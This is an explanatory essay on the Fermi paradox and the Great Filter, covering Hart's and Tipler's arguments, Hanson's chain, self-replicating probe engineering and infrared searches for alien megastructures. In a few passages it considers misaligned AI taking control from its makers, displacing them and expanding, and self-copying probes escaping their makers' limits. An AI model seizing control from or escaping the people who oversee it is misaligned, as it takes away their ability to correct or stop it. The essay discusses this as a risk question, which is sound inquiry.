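# The Fermi paradox, the Great Filter and what they imply about AI risk

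## From Fermi's question to the Great Filter

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the expectation that alien civilizations are common and the absence of any sign of them. The expectation rests on the size and age of the universe. Our galaxy holds on the order of 100 billion stars, and the observable universe holds about 10²². Many of those stars have planets, and many are much older than the Sun. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) estimates that if life is common, and technology takes about as long to evolve elsewhere as it took on Earth, other civilizations should have arisen on average 2.5 billion years before ours.

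The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it extremely unlikely that lifeless matter on a given planet will lead to a visibly expanding civilization. Part of the filter may still lie ahead of humanity. One candidate for that part is misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. This debate concerns misaligned AI that is also capable enough to take control from its makers.

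What the lack of visible alien civilizations implies about the danger from advanced AI depends on whether such an AI could be what stops civilizations, whether it would itself spread and become visible, and where the obstacle to expansion probably lies.

### A lunch at Los Alamos

The paradox takes its name from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his companions some version of "where is everybody?" over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, most likely in the summer of 1950. Fermi published nothing on the subject and died in 1954. What survives is a set of letters from the three physicists who ate with him, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. Jones, in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985), collected the letters and dated the lunch by a New Yorker cartoon of May 20, 1950, which Konopinski remembered talking about on the walk over. (It showed little green men carrying New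 York's missing trash cans into a flying saucer.)

All three men remembered the question, but they agreed on little else. Teller thought that not much came of it, except perhaps a remark that the nearest living beings may be very far away. York remembered Fermi calculating the probability of an Earth-like planet, of life on such a planet, and of humans given life, as well as the likely duration of high technology. York wrote that Fermi concluded from these calculations that visitors ought to have reached Earth long ago and many times over. York also thought Fermi had explained their absence by suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilizations might not last long enough to attempt it.

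None of this is the argument that aliens do not exist, which the astronomer Michael Hart published later, in 1975. Gray (2015), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traces the phrase "Fermi paradox" to 1977 and holds that Fermi doubted interstellar travel rather than the existence of aliens. Gray is right that no witness heard Fermi deny that aliens exist, but the claim that he doubted interstellar travel is less certain. It relies on York's memory of the possible explanations Fermi gave, and York told Jones that he was hazy about those remarks and that Jones should probably discount them. York better remembered Fermi's calculation, which predicted many visits and is already half of the paradox.

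### Hart's argument and Tipler's machines

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began with the observation that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now, which he called Fact A. He argued that if such beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonized the Galaxy, as humans colonized the Earth. Because they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. Most of the paper argues against other explanations of Fact A.

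One possible explanation for the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth is that interstellar travel is infeasible. Hart thought that neither the fuel nor the travel time was prohibitive, a judgment that depends on engineering calculations. Another is that nobody has had time to arrive. Hart calculated that ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, with no pause between voyages, would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, and that pauses about as long as the voyages would roughly double that. A civilization that is still on its way must therefore have set out within the last two million years or so. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so the first starfaring species would have taken about 5,000 times as long to appear as humans then took to follow it. Hart called this possible but highly unlikely.

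Perhaps the aliens chose not to come. They might prefer contemplation, or keep the Earth as a nature reserve, or destroy themselves in nuclear wars before they can travel. Hart's answer to all of these is the same, and it matters for everything that follows. A taste for contemplation could explain why the inhabitants of a planet around Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC. It would have to hold in 599,000 BC as well, and in every later millennium, and for the inhabitants of every other system too. One or two civilizations may have blown themselves up, Hart wrote, but it is implausible that every one of 10,000 did. The same reply covers the idea that aliens visited long ago and left, since someone must then explain why nobody else came to stay. (Hart also complained that such explanations are untestable. That is a weaker objection, because an untestable explanation can still be true.)

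Hart mentioned robots in a single sentence, but Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, put them at the center of the argument in 1980. He proposed colonization by self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find. They are also called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of self-copying machines. In the passage that Gray quotes, Tipler estimated that such machines could explore or colonize the Galaxy in less than 300 million years with present-day rockets. That is much longer than Hart's wave of ships would take, but still only about 3 percent of the Galaxy's age.

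The larger change was in the cost. The founders need to build only enough probes to make sure that one copies itself in another system. Its descendants can then reach the rest of the Galaxy "with no further expense to the original species" (Tipler, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell*, 2026). This strengthens Hart's reply to explanations based on motive, because Tipler's argument needs only one group with the means to launch a few machines once, while Hart's needed a society that wanted to migrate.

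### Sagan, Newman and the danger of self-copying probes

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman raised two objections to the argument, the first about how fast settlement would spread. They noted that Rome took much longer to build than the day a person needs to walk across it. As Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II* recounts, they expected settlement to spread drastically slower than ships can fly if civilizations limit their population growth, colonies have finite lives, or societies eventually lose interest in expansion.

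That objection has force against Hart's colonists but much less against machines that have no population policy. Sagan and Newman therefore made a different argument against Tipler in their 1983 paper "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, the paper argues that self-copying probes are too much like viruses for anyone to build, because they would endanger their makers and every species they met. A forum summary, *Fermi paradox paper touching on FAI*, explains that copying errors might leave some probes able and inclined to wipe out the home world, or to escape any limit on their reproduction until they had turned all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. A wise civilization would foresee this and not build them. This is essentially a worry about machines escaping their makers' control.

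Tipler answered Sagan in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that anyone can think of ways to avoid the conclusion. Civilizations might destroy themselves first, or an advanced civilization might be able to do all it wants with the resources of its own star system, a view he attributed to Sagan. Tipler believed neither and expected self-reproducing intelligent machines to explore space, partly because computers were improving so fast.

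Tipler's logic is stronger, for the reason Hart gave. Prudence can explain the absence of probes only if every civilization is prudent at all times. If even one reckless civilization among thousands had released the runaway machines that Sagan and Newman feared, the results should be visible, so the danger they described is a reason to expect more signs of alien activity. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) also calls the counter-arguments weak, including Sagan's sociological ones. The exchange did not settle whether the probes can be built at all, or whether aliens exist.

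Gray reports that in 1981 Senator William Proxmire ended the funding of NASA's program to search for extraterrestrial intelligence, citing Tipler's argument that beings able to communicate between stars would already be in the solar system.

### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake had meanwhile given the optimists their standard tool. In 1961 he wrote the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy as a product, much like the one York remembered from Fermi's lunch:

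N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- N is the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that we could detect now.
- R is the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year.
- fp is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- ne is the number of planets in each such system with conditions suitable for life.
- fl is the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears.
- fi is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence appears.
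- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that come to send out detectable signals.
- L is the number of years for which they go on sending.

As a made-up example, suppose two stars form per year, all with planets, and each system has an average of 0.2 suitable planets. Suppose also that life, intelligence and signals each appear half the time, and that a civilization transmits for 10,000 years. The product is 500 civilizations. If only the chance that life appears changes, from one half to one in a billion, the product falls to one in a million, and almost every galaxy like ours would be silent. Nobody knows which of the two chances is nearer the truth, so Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* for using distributions over the factors instead of single guesses.

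A less discussed feature of the equation is that its last factor, L, is a lifetime. Hanson (1998) points out in *The Great Filter* that this assumes eventual disaster, because each civilization is supposed to vanish after L years and never return. The equation also has no term for spreading. It counts isolated transmitters, each tied to its home star, whereas Hart and Tipler were concerned with a civilization that fills thousands of systems and could survive the loss of any one of them.

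### Hanson's chain

Hanson's essay replaced the lifetime with a last step in which a civilization expands. His best guess at the path from a star to visible colonization had nine steps, and he did not claim that the list was complete:

1. The right star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life, with a cell nucleus
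5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Where humanity is now
9. A colonization explosion

Hanson used "explosion" to mean a lasting expansion at close to the speed of light that uses most of the resources it reaches and visibly changes stars and galaxies. Biologists have plausible accounts of why each early step was not especially hard, and technological optimists have a plausible account of why humanity's descendants might take the last step, an explosion, within a million years. Together, these accounts imply that signs of engineering should be visible across the sky. Astronomers instead see stars and galaxies that ordinary physics explains well without life, so at least one of the accounts must be wrong.

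Suppose that 10²⁰ stars are close enough and old enough that an expansion starting from any of them could be visible by now. (This is a deliberately low round number; Hanson's figure is nearer 10²².) Let p be the chance that a given star produces such an expansion, and treat the stars as independent. The expected number of visible expansions is 10²⁰ × p, and the chance of seeing none is about e raised to the power of minus that number. If p were 10⁻¹⁹, we should expect ten expansions, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. If p were 10⁻²⁰, we should expect one, and the chance of seeing none would be about 37 percent. At 10⁻²¹, it would be about 90 percent. So p is probably not much above 10⁻²⁰. It could be far lower, because seeing no expansions gives only an upper limit on p.

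This number limits only visible expansion, so a galaxy could hold a thousand civilizations that stay at home without violating that limit. The distinction between existing and visibly expanding also answers part of Gray's complaint that there is no paradox because radio astronomers have searched only a small part of the spectrum. That complaint is a good reply to anyone who infers from radio silence that nobody is out there, but a poor reply to Hanson. As Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) observe in *The Great Filter*, astronomers would readily have noticed the last step in his chain. Gray also objects that the argument assumes that interstellar colonization is feasible and that its results persist. This objection does apply to Hanson, because if either assumption fails, the silence needs much less explaining.

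A chain of moderately unlikely events can easily have a probability as low as 10⁻²⁰, even though a chance that small would seem implausible for any one event. Hanson suggested about nine hard biological steps, plus the need for a suitable planet and for a civilization that neither destroys itself nor permanently bans colonization. If each of these eleven conditions has a 1 in 100 chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is 10⁻²².

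The same arithmetic explains why Hanson had little patience with Sagan and Newman's hope that surviving civilizations all lose interest in territory. If 999 civilizations in 1,000 became peaceful and stayed home, that would account for three of the twenty powers of ten. To account for most of the filter, exceptions would have to be far rarer than one in 1,000, and Hanson found no argument in their work for expecting that.

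### Early and late filters

An early filter is a step that humanity has already passed, such as abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, and a late filter is a step still ahead. The ceiling on p applies to the whole chain, so the chance that a star produces a civilization at our stage, multiplied by the chance that such a civilization later expands visibly, cannot be much more than 10⁻²⁰. If the early filters are weaker, the late ones must therefore be stronger.

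| Chance that a star produces a civilization at our stage | Expected number among 10²⁰ stars | Rough ceiling on the chance that each one expands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 1 in 100 billion (about one per galaxy) | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ or less | about one or fewer | none |

The second row is for one civilization per galaxy. Many people would call that guess pessimistic, but the future still looks terrible if it is right.

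The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this reasoning in his well-known essay *Where Are They?* (2008) to explain why he hoped that probes would find Mars sterile. If life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, it would probably have started on millions of others. That would rule out abiogenesis as an early filter and suggest that the improbable step comes later. Fossils of something like a trilobite would be worse news than bacteria, and the remains of a vertebrate would be worse still, because more complex life would rule out more of the steps behind us and make it more likely that the filter lies ahead.

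Bostrom also argued that a late filter must stop virtually every civilization that reaches it. Asteroid impacts do not qualify, because some civilizations would be lucky enough to avoid them. Neither does a collapse followed by recovery, because even a thousand delays of a thousand years each would matter little to a species with a head start of hundreds of millions of years. He thought the best candidates were technologies that nearly every advanced civilization discovers and that nearly always lead to disaster. His list of possible catastrophes includes superintelligent AI with destructive goals, although an AI that destroys its makers might then expand in their place, which would leave the silence unexplained.

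An early filter does not make humanity safe, because, as Bostrom says, the steps before and after our present stage could both be very improbable, and the sky would look just as empty. A late filter need not be lethal, either. Hanson considered the possibility that fast travel between stars is effectively impossible even for advanced machines, in which case humanity might have good chances of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system. Bostrom's fear of human extinction therefore follows only if the late filter is lethal. Hanson thought that most of the filter probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence.

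### Updating on evidence, and on being here at all

Bostrom's Mars argument is an example of Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The new odds of one hypothesis against another are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second.

Suppose, for illustration, that you think it equally likely that life starts easily and that it almost never starts, and that Mars would show traces of an independent origin with probability 20 percent if life starts easily and one in a million if it does not. Finding such traces would multiply the odds that life starts easily by 200,000. Finding none would multiply them by 0.8, lowering the probability from 50 percent to about 44 percent. So a fossil on Mars could be very bad news, but finding no traces of life there would be only slightly reassuring.

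Bostrom explains why we cannot conclude that life and intelligence are fairly likely to arise just because they arose on Earth. Whether intelligent life arises on a good share of suitable planets or on only one in a million billion, a large enough universe will contain some observers, and all of them will find that intelligence arose on their own planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can find themselves only where observers are possible.

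The same effect weakens Hart's Fact A as evidence. If an expanding civilization had taken over the solar system a billion years ago, humans would probably never have evolved. We might therefore see no aliens on Earth even in a fairly crowded universe. The effect does less to weaken Hanson's broader observation that distant stars and galaxies also look untouched.

Philosophers disagree about how to account for selection effects, and most of the debate concerns two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers of your kind that actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist.

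A simple example has two possible worlds, equally likely beforehand. In the first, the filter is early, and only one civilization ever reaches humanity's present stage. In the second, the filter is late, and a hundred civilizations of the same size reach that stage but none expands. You know only that you live in a civilization at this stage and that the sky is empty. If "observers of your kind" means people in civilizations at this stage, then on SSA a random pick from them was certain to see what you see in either world, so the odds stay even. On SIA, the second world becomes a hundred times as likely as the first because it contains a hundred times as many people in your situation, so the probability of a late filter rises from 50 percent to about 99 percent.

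## Engineering calculations: how fast machines could spread between stars and galaxies

The last step in Hanson's chain is a civilization that spreads visibly across space. Nobody can test directly whether this step is possible, but researchers can use known physics and cautious assumptions about machines that do not exist yet to calculate how far and how fast those machines could travel.

### How a self-replicating probe multiplies

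A self-replicating probe would arrive at a star, slow down and land on an asteroid or a small moon. There it would set up a power supply, mine ore, make tools and build a factory to produce new probes, each with its own copy of the blueprints. Robert Freitas published a detailed design in 1980. According to *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), the part of his machine that copied itself would weigh 500 tons and take 500 years to make a copy, largely because it would gather fuel slowly.

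If each probe makes one copy per cycle and both go on copying, the number of probes doubles every cycle. Ten cycles give 1,024 probes, and 37 give about 137 billion, more than one for every star in the Galaxy. At Freitas's 500 years per cycle, that would take 18,500 years. The real process would take longer, since even light needs about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. The probes would soon run out of unvisited stars nearby, and their number could then grow only as fast as the outermost probes reached new stars.

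Probes that cannot replicate explore the Galaxy very slowly. Cotta and Morales simulated such probes in *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009). Four probes needed about 12 billion years to explore a quarter of the Galaxy, and eight needed about 3 billion.

### Crossing the Galaxy

The outer edge of the explored region, which the literature calls the front, moves more slowly than the probes themselves because each new probe has to wait for its parent to build it. For hops of length d at speed v, with a copying delay T at each stop, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, give the simplest version of the formula:

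front speed = d / (d/v + T)

At a tenth of the speed of light and with no delays, a front of probes would cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years in a million years. If the probes hop ten light-years at a time, each flight lasts a century. Taking another century to copy themselves at each stop would double the crossing time, as in Hart's calculation, and Freitas's figure of 500 years would raise it to six million years. Even if each stop took 10,000 years, the crossing would take about 100 million years, or 1 percent of the Galaxy's age. Copying speed therefore hardly affects the conclusion, provided that the machines can copy themselves at all.

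### "Eternity in six hours"

Armstrong and Sandberg, two researchers at Oxford University, asked whether a civilization could also reach other galaxies. They used exploratory engineering, which looks for designs that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do deliberately whatever nature already does, and that machines can take over any task a person can perform.

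To supply the energy, Armstrong and Sandberg proposed taking Mercury apart and turning it into a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the Sun that captures much of its light. Half of the planet's mass would be enough for a shell of mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimeter thick. The work would begin with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the captured energy would go to launching material into space. Each batch would take five years to become working collectors, which would then beam power back for more mining. On these assumptions, Mercury would be dismantled in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

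The paper gives no doubling time, but growing from one square kilometer to a full shell takes about 55 doublings, or one every seven or eight months on average. A new collector would need about three days to gather the energy to lift its replacement, so the five-year processing delay accounts for nearly all of the time. If that delay were fifty years, building the shell would take a few centuries.

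The swarm then powers electromagnetic launchers, which stay at home, so a probe needs to carry rocket fuel only for braking. This is a severe requirement. The relativistic rocket equation relates the change in speed, Δv, to the masses before and after braking, m₀ and m₁:

Δv = c × tanh(k × ln(m₀/m₁))

c is the speed of light and k measures how much push the fuel gives: 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. To stop when travelling at half the speed of light, a fission rocket must start out about a million times as heavy as its payload. To stop a 30-gram payload travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light, the rocket would have to outweigh Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore chose a speed for each fuel that it could handle.

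"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that the replicator, the part that copies itself, could weigh 30 grams, and keeps Freitas's 500 tons as an upper limit. The paper bases the lower figure on a comparison with an acorn, which can weigh a single gram and is already a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns.

| Braking fuel | Cruising speed | Launch mass with a 30 g replicator | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
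|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tons | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% of light speed | 15 tons | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% of light speed | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times assume that the swarm captures the Sun's whole output, turns a third of it into useful power and loses half of that in the launchers. The number of galaxies in reach is finite because the expansion of the universe carries distant ones away faster than a probe can follow. The six hours in the title is the launch time for fusion probes, the slowest of the light designs to launch. No one knows how to build a 30-gram replicator, but the argument does not depend on it, because a launch time of 11,400 years is also very short on a cosmic scale.

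Extra probes are necessary for each galaxy because dust could destroy some on the way. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a probe could survive no more than this. Getting one probe to its destination requires sending e^(dAρ) probes, where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. With a cross-section of one square centimeter, this comes to about 31 for the farthest galaxies, which they rounded up to 40.

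That cross-section is hard to believe for the heavier probes. Thirty-five tons of solid uranium with a cross-section of one square centimeter would be 18 kilometers long. A more compact probe would hit far more dust, and because the number of probes needed grows exponentially with cross-section, it would soon become absurd. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that dust and rocket efficiency are the weakest parts of the design. Shields might help, and so might shorter trips, since probes traveling a tenth as far could pass through dust ten times as dense with the same losses. The claim that a civilization could send probes directly to every reachable galaxy is therefore weaker than the claim that it could spread to the nearest ones and continue from there.

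Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated how many galaxies travelers could have reached us from by now. At half the speed of light, travelers who set out two billion years ago could have come from any of 2.6 million galaxies. At 99 percent of the speed of light, if they set out five billion years ago, the number is 388 million. So if such trips are possible, expanding civilizations must be rare across millions of galaxies, not just in our own.

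Armstrong and Sandberg show that no known physical law prevents machines from spreading between galaxies and that enough energy is available. They don't show that anyone would want to do this or that the machines would last. A trip to the Andromeda galaxy at half the speed of light takes about five million years, and trips to the farthest targets take billions. They assume that a dormant probe can wait that long and then work, although no spacecraft has yet operated for even a century.

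### What slows settlers down

A smooth front is a simplification, and in more detailed models expansion can stall. *The Fermi Paradox* (Landis 1998) treats settlement as a percolation problem, like water seeping through porous rock. Ships have a maximum range, so each colony can reach only about five neighboring stars, by Landis's estimate. Each new colony founds colonies of its own with probability P, and otherwise never does. Below a critical value of P, every expansion is eventually enclosed by colonies that don't expand further. Above it, expansion continues indefinitely but leaves unsettled pockets, and Earth might lie in one of them.

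Landis's model assumes that colonies uninterested in expansion stay that way for good. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, reran it with P at one third, the value at which settlement halts in Landis's version, and tested two changes separately. In the first, colonies eventually died, which opened gaps in the shell of uninterested colonies. In the second, each colony had a 1 percent chance per time step of changing its mind about expansion. Either change let settlement spread through the whole simulated region, although colonies that died too quickly could end the entire civilization. Hart's objection therefore applies to Landis's model too, because every colony in the shell has to stay uninterested forever.

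Other simulations disagree about how large the empty pockets would be. Hair and Hedman found that most pockets filled in and the largest was roughly 30 light-years across, according to Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012). *Invasion Percolation Solves Fermi Paradox but Challenges SETI Projects* (Galera, Galanti and Kinouchi, 2018) describes a model in which settlement grows slowly and leaves large voids.

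Most of these models treat stars as stationary, but Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues let them move, as real stars do. Their simulations placed 10,000 settleable systems in a box, gave each a random velocity, and had every settled system send a ship to whichever unsettled one it could reach soonest. They also assumed that only some systems are worth settling, which they called the Aurora effect, after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel in which a seemingly habitable world turns out to be unlivable.

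If stars were stationary, settlement could stop spreading when too few suitable systems were within range. For ships with a range of ten light-years in the Sun's neighborhood, the calculation implies that about 38 percent of systems must be settleable for nearly all the settleable ones to form one connected network. But stars move, so settlers can wait until a suitable system drifts into range, and the spread never stops permanently. The fastest stars would carry settlement across the Galaxy within about 300 million years, however slow or short-ranged the ships. Settlements would also multiply fast enough to fill the Galaxy if each founded just one successful daughter every 270 million years.

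The outcome changes when settlements die. If T is the average time between successful launches and L is the average life of a settlement, the share of settleable systems that are occupied levels off at 1 − T/L. Settlements that last a million years and launch successfully every 200,000 years would occupy 80 percent. The formula implies that the civilization dies out if L is shorter than T, but clusters survived even then in the simulations, because close neighbors kept resettling one another while large regions around them stayed empty. In one case, with 3 percent of systems settleable and settlements lasting a million years, a system like ours had about a 10 percent chance of having gone unsettled for the past million years. In a run where only a few clusters survived, the chance was about 89 percent.

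This is a good answer to Hart, because aliens could be common in the Galaxy without being here now. But a million years is a short window in Earth's 4.5-billion-year history, and the authors expect the intermediate probabilities to shrink as the window lengthens. The model is a weaker answer to Hanson, because a galaxy with many occupied systems would still contain plenty of visible technology.

### Why machines have fewer limits

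Most planetary systems have the metal, rock and starlight a machine needs, but fewer have a world that settlers could live on. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, therefore calls the Aurora effect "plausibly muted for machine replication". If machines can use nearly every system, the usable share near the Sun is well above the 38 percent threshold, and the front can advance without waiting for stars to drift. Some systems may still be unsuitable, since Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects probes to seek out stars with enough heavy elements.

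Crewed ships and probes differ just as much in the energy they need. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite an estimate for a ship carrying 10,000 people at a twentieth of the speed of light. It would weigh ten million tons and use as much energy as a civilization of 900 billion people filling the solar system produces in about six years. A society might well refuse to spend that much energy, or stop after a few failures. Probes can also keep going after the society that launched them has died, as Wiley points out, so short-lived civilizations do not imply short-lived expansions. An AI that had displaced its makers would have the machines' advantage in each of these comparisons. The best models of stalled settlement therefore do little to explain why we see no such AI.

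Machines also have problems, above all copying errors. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) attributes the absence of probes to error catastrophe, in which mistakes build up over generations until the copies no longer work. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues that probes would face hazards just as living species do, so their numbers would grow far more slowly than exponentially, though some might still spread widely. Chyba and Hand suggested that mutant probes might prey on the others.

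On copying errors, Wiley replies that engineers can build in checks that stop any faulty copy from working. He adds that a human body goes through some 100,000 times as many cell divisions as a galactic expansion needs copies, often without a single cancer. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because many people do get cancer, and dividing a cell in a warm body is easier than rebuilding an entire industry from asteroid rock after a century or more in space. A better reason to discount the problem is that errors build up over successive generations of copies, and the generations can be few. Crossing the Galaxy in ten-light-year hops takes about 10,000 generations, but Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to distant targets and need only two or three.

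The objection that mutant probes would prey on the others is weaker. A predator that appears on one side of the expansion cannot catch probes already flying away on the other, so at most it keeps probes out of the region behind it. Kipping cites a 2019 study by Duncan Forgan, which found that predators generally do not reduce the probe population meaningfully.

### How close humanity is

Armstrong and Sandberg allowed a few millennia for humans to develop self-replicators. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, thinks the technology is near. In the abstract of his 2022 paper, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), he reports that his group had 3D-printed electric motors and identified a way to print circuits for neural networks. The motors might one day be made from materials available in every star system. In 2025 he added that the Moon would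 be an ideal manufacturing base and that nuclear reactors of an early British type could feasibly be built from lunar materials. He expects practical interstellar propulsion within half a century and thinks self-replication may arrive first. His probes would also need a capable AI to run them, and he doubts that systems built on language models would be capable enough, because they lack direct contact with the physical world.

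These are components and plans. A machine that makes all its own parts, including the computer chips, from raw rock and without help is much harder to build, and Ellery's printed motors are only weak evidence about when it will exist.

Speed is less of an obstacle. According to Centauri Dreams, the astronomer Jason Wright has calculated that an expansion front moving about as fast as the Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, could reach every star in the Galaxy within two billion years. But at that speed a ten-light-year trip takes more than 100,000 years, and the probe would still have to be able to start mining when it arrived.

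## Telescope searches: what astronomers have looked for and not found

If machines can cross a galaxy in a few million years and run on starlight, a survey of enough galaxies should find one that machines have filled. Astronomers have surveyed about 100,000 galaxies and found none. How much we can learn from finding nothing depends on how much energy the aliens use. Astronomers would have noticed a civilization that captured nearly all the light of one of these galaxies, but they could have missed a transmitter near almost any star in our own Galaxy, even one as strong as the most powerful on Earth. They could also have missed a small, dormant probe in the Solar System.

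### Why energy use is hard to hide

Almost all the energy a civilization collects from starlight ends up as heat, whether it is used to move things, build things or compute. The collectors must radiate that heat away as fast as they absorb light, or they will keep getting hotter. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson concluded that astronomers could search for advanced civilizations by looking for the infrared glow of this waste heat. His reasoning applies to an AI as well as to its makers, because computers turn nearly all the power they draw into heat.

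A warm body radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 2,900 micrometers divided by its temperature in kelvins. A Dyson swarm at 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, would therefore shine brightest near 10 micrometers, in the mid-infrared, where ordinary stars are faint compared with their visible light. If such a swarm captured a tenth of the light of a star like the Sun, the star would look only 10 percent dimmer in visible light, which would not seem unusual. At 12 micrometers, however, the swarm would be more than sixty times as bright as the star.

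A civilization could try to hide by running its swarm colder, but the heat each square meter radiates falls with the fourth power of the temperature. A complete swarm around the Sun, radiating from its outer side, would be at 300 kelvins if it were 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. To run at 30 kelvins, it would need 10,000 times the area and so 100 times the radius. It would still give off the same total heat, but at wavelengths near 100 micrometers, which the satellite used for most of the searches below could not detect. Hiding this way is therefore possible in principle, but whether any civilization would build such a large swarm to do it depends on its motives.

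### A hundred thousand galaxies

Hart's argument about our Galaxy applies to every other one, so most galaxies should be either empty of spacefaring species or full of them. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) reports a search for full ones. The project, called G-HAT ("Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies"), used the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), a satellite that mapped the whole sky at four wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometers. WISE was about 1,000 times as sensitive as IRAS, the satellite that earlier searches had relied on.

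The team kept only objects large enough on the sky to look extended, which removed most of the dusty stars and very distant galaxies that can be mistaken for alien engineering. They excluded the crowded band around the plane of the Milky Way, inspected about 76,000 images by eye, and ended with a catalog of the 563 reddest objects. To estimate how much waste heat each galaxy could contain, they modeled it as a mixture of old stars and alien machinery, with no dust. Real galaxies contain dust, which absorbs starlight and glows in the mid-infrared, as alien machinery would. The team's method counts that glow as waste heat, so each result is an upper limit on the energy aliens could be using.

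No galaxy appeared to convert more than 85 percent of its starlight into infrared light, and only 50 appeared to convert more than 50 percent. The highest was NGC 4355, where the infrared light comes from matter around an active central black hole, and the third highest was Arp 220, which is well known for rapid star formation. Griffith and colleagues thought all 50 were probably natural, though they had not checked each one rigorously. The only earlier search of this kind in the refereed literature had covered 163 galaxies.

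If one galaxy in 33,000 were full, a sample of 100,000 would contain about three on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 5 percent. Full galaxies are therefore probably rarer than that. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, the sample holds about 10¹⁶ stars, so probably fewer than one star in about 3 × 10¹⁵ has given rise to a civilization that now captures more than 85 percent of its galaxy's light. An AI that displaced its makers and then captured that much light would count as such a civilization.

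This is the best direct evidence that the Great Filter exists, but it covers far fewer than the 10²⁰ stars used to illustrate Hanson's argument. The rest are in galaxies too small or too distant for WISE to resolve. The claim that astronomers would have noticed an expansion in those galaxies rests on a reasonable judgment about what would look strange, not on a search.

The survey is also much less sensitive to civilizations that use only a small share of their galaxy's starlight. Waste heat equal to a few percent of the starlight would be noticeable in an elliptical galaxy with no dust. But in a dusty spiral like ours, a civilization could use 10 percent of the starlight and its waste heat would look like ordinary star formation.

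### Seven strange stars

Inside the Milky Way, astronomers can look for individual swarms. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) combined WISE data with distances and visible-light data from Gaia and near-infrared data from 2MASS. They calculated how 265 ordinary stars would look inside swarms at 100 to 700 kelvins that captured 10 to 90 percent of the starlight, then searched for real stars that matched.

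| Requirement | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within about 1,000 light-years and in all three catalogs | 5 million |
| Detected at both 12 and 22 micrometers | 320,000 |
| Close match to one of 220,745 model swarms | 11,243 |
| Outside dusty nebulae, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, flickering or an unreliable distance | 5,137 |
| Clear infrared signal | 368 |
| No visible problem in the images | 7 |

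Of the remaining 368 stars, 328 were blends, in which another object close by in the sky supplied some of the infrared light. After other exclusions, seven candidates were left, labeled A to G. All are M dwarfs, small red stars that are the most common kind in the Galaxy. Their infrared light is consistent with swarms that capture between 3 and 16 percent of the starlight. Warm dust could also explain it, but astronomers had never seen so much around a mature M dwarf. Suazo and colleagues said it was premature to attribute the infrared light to Dyson swarms.

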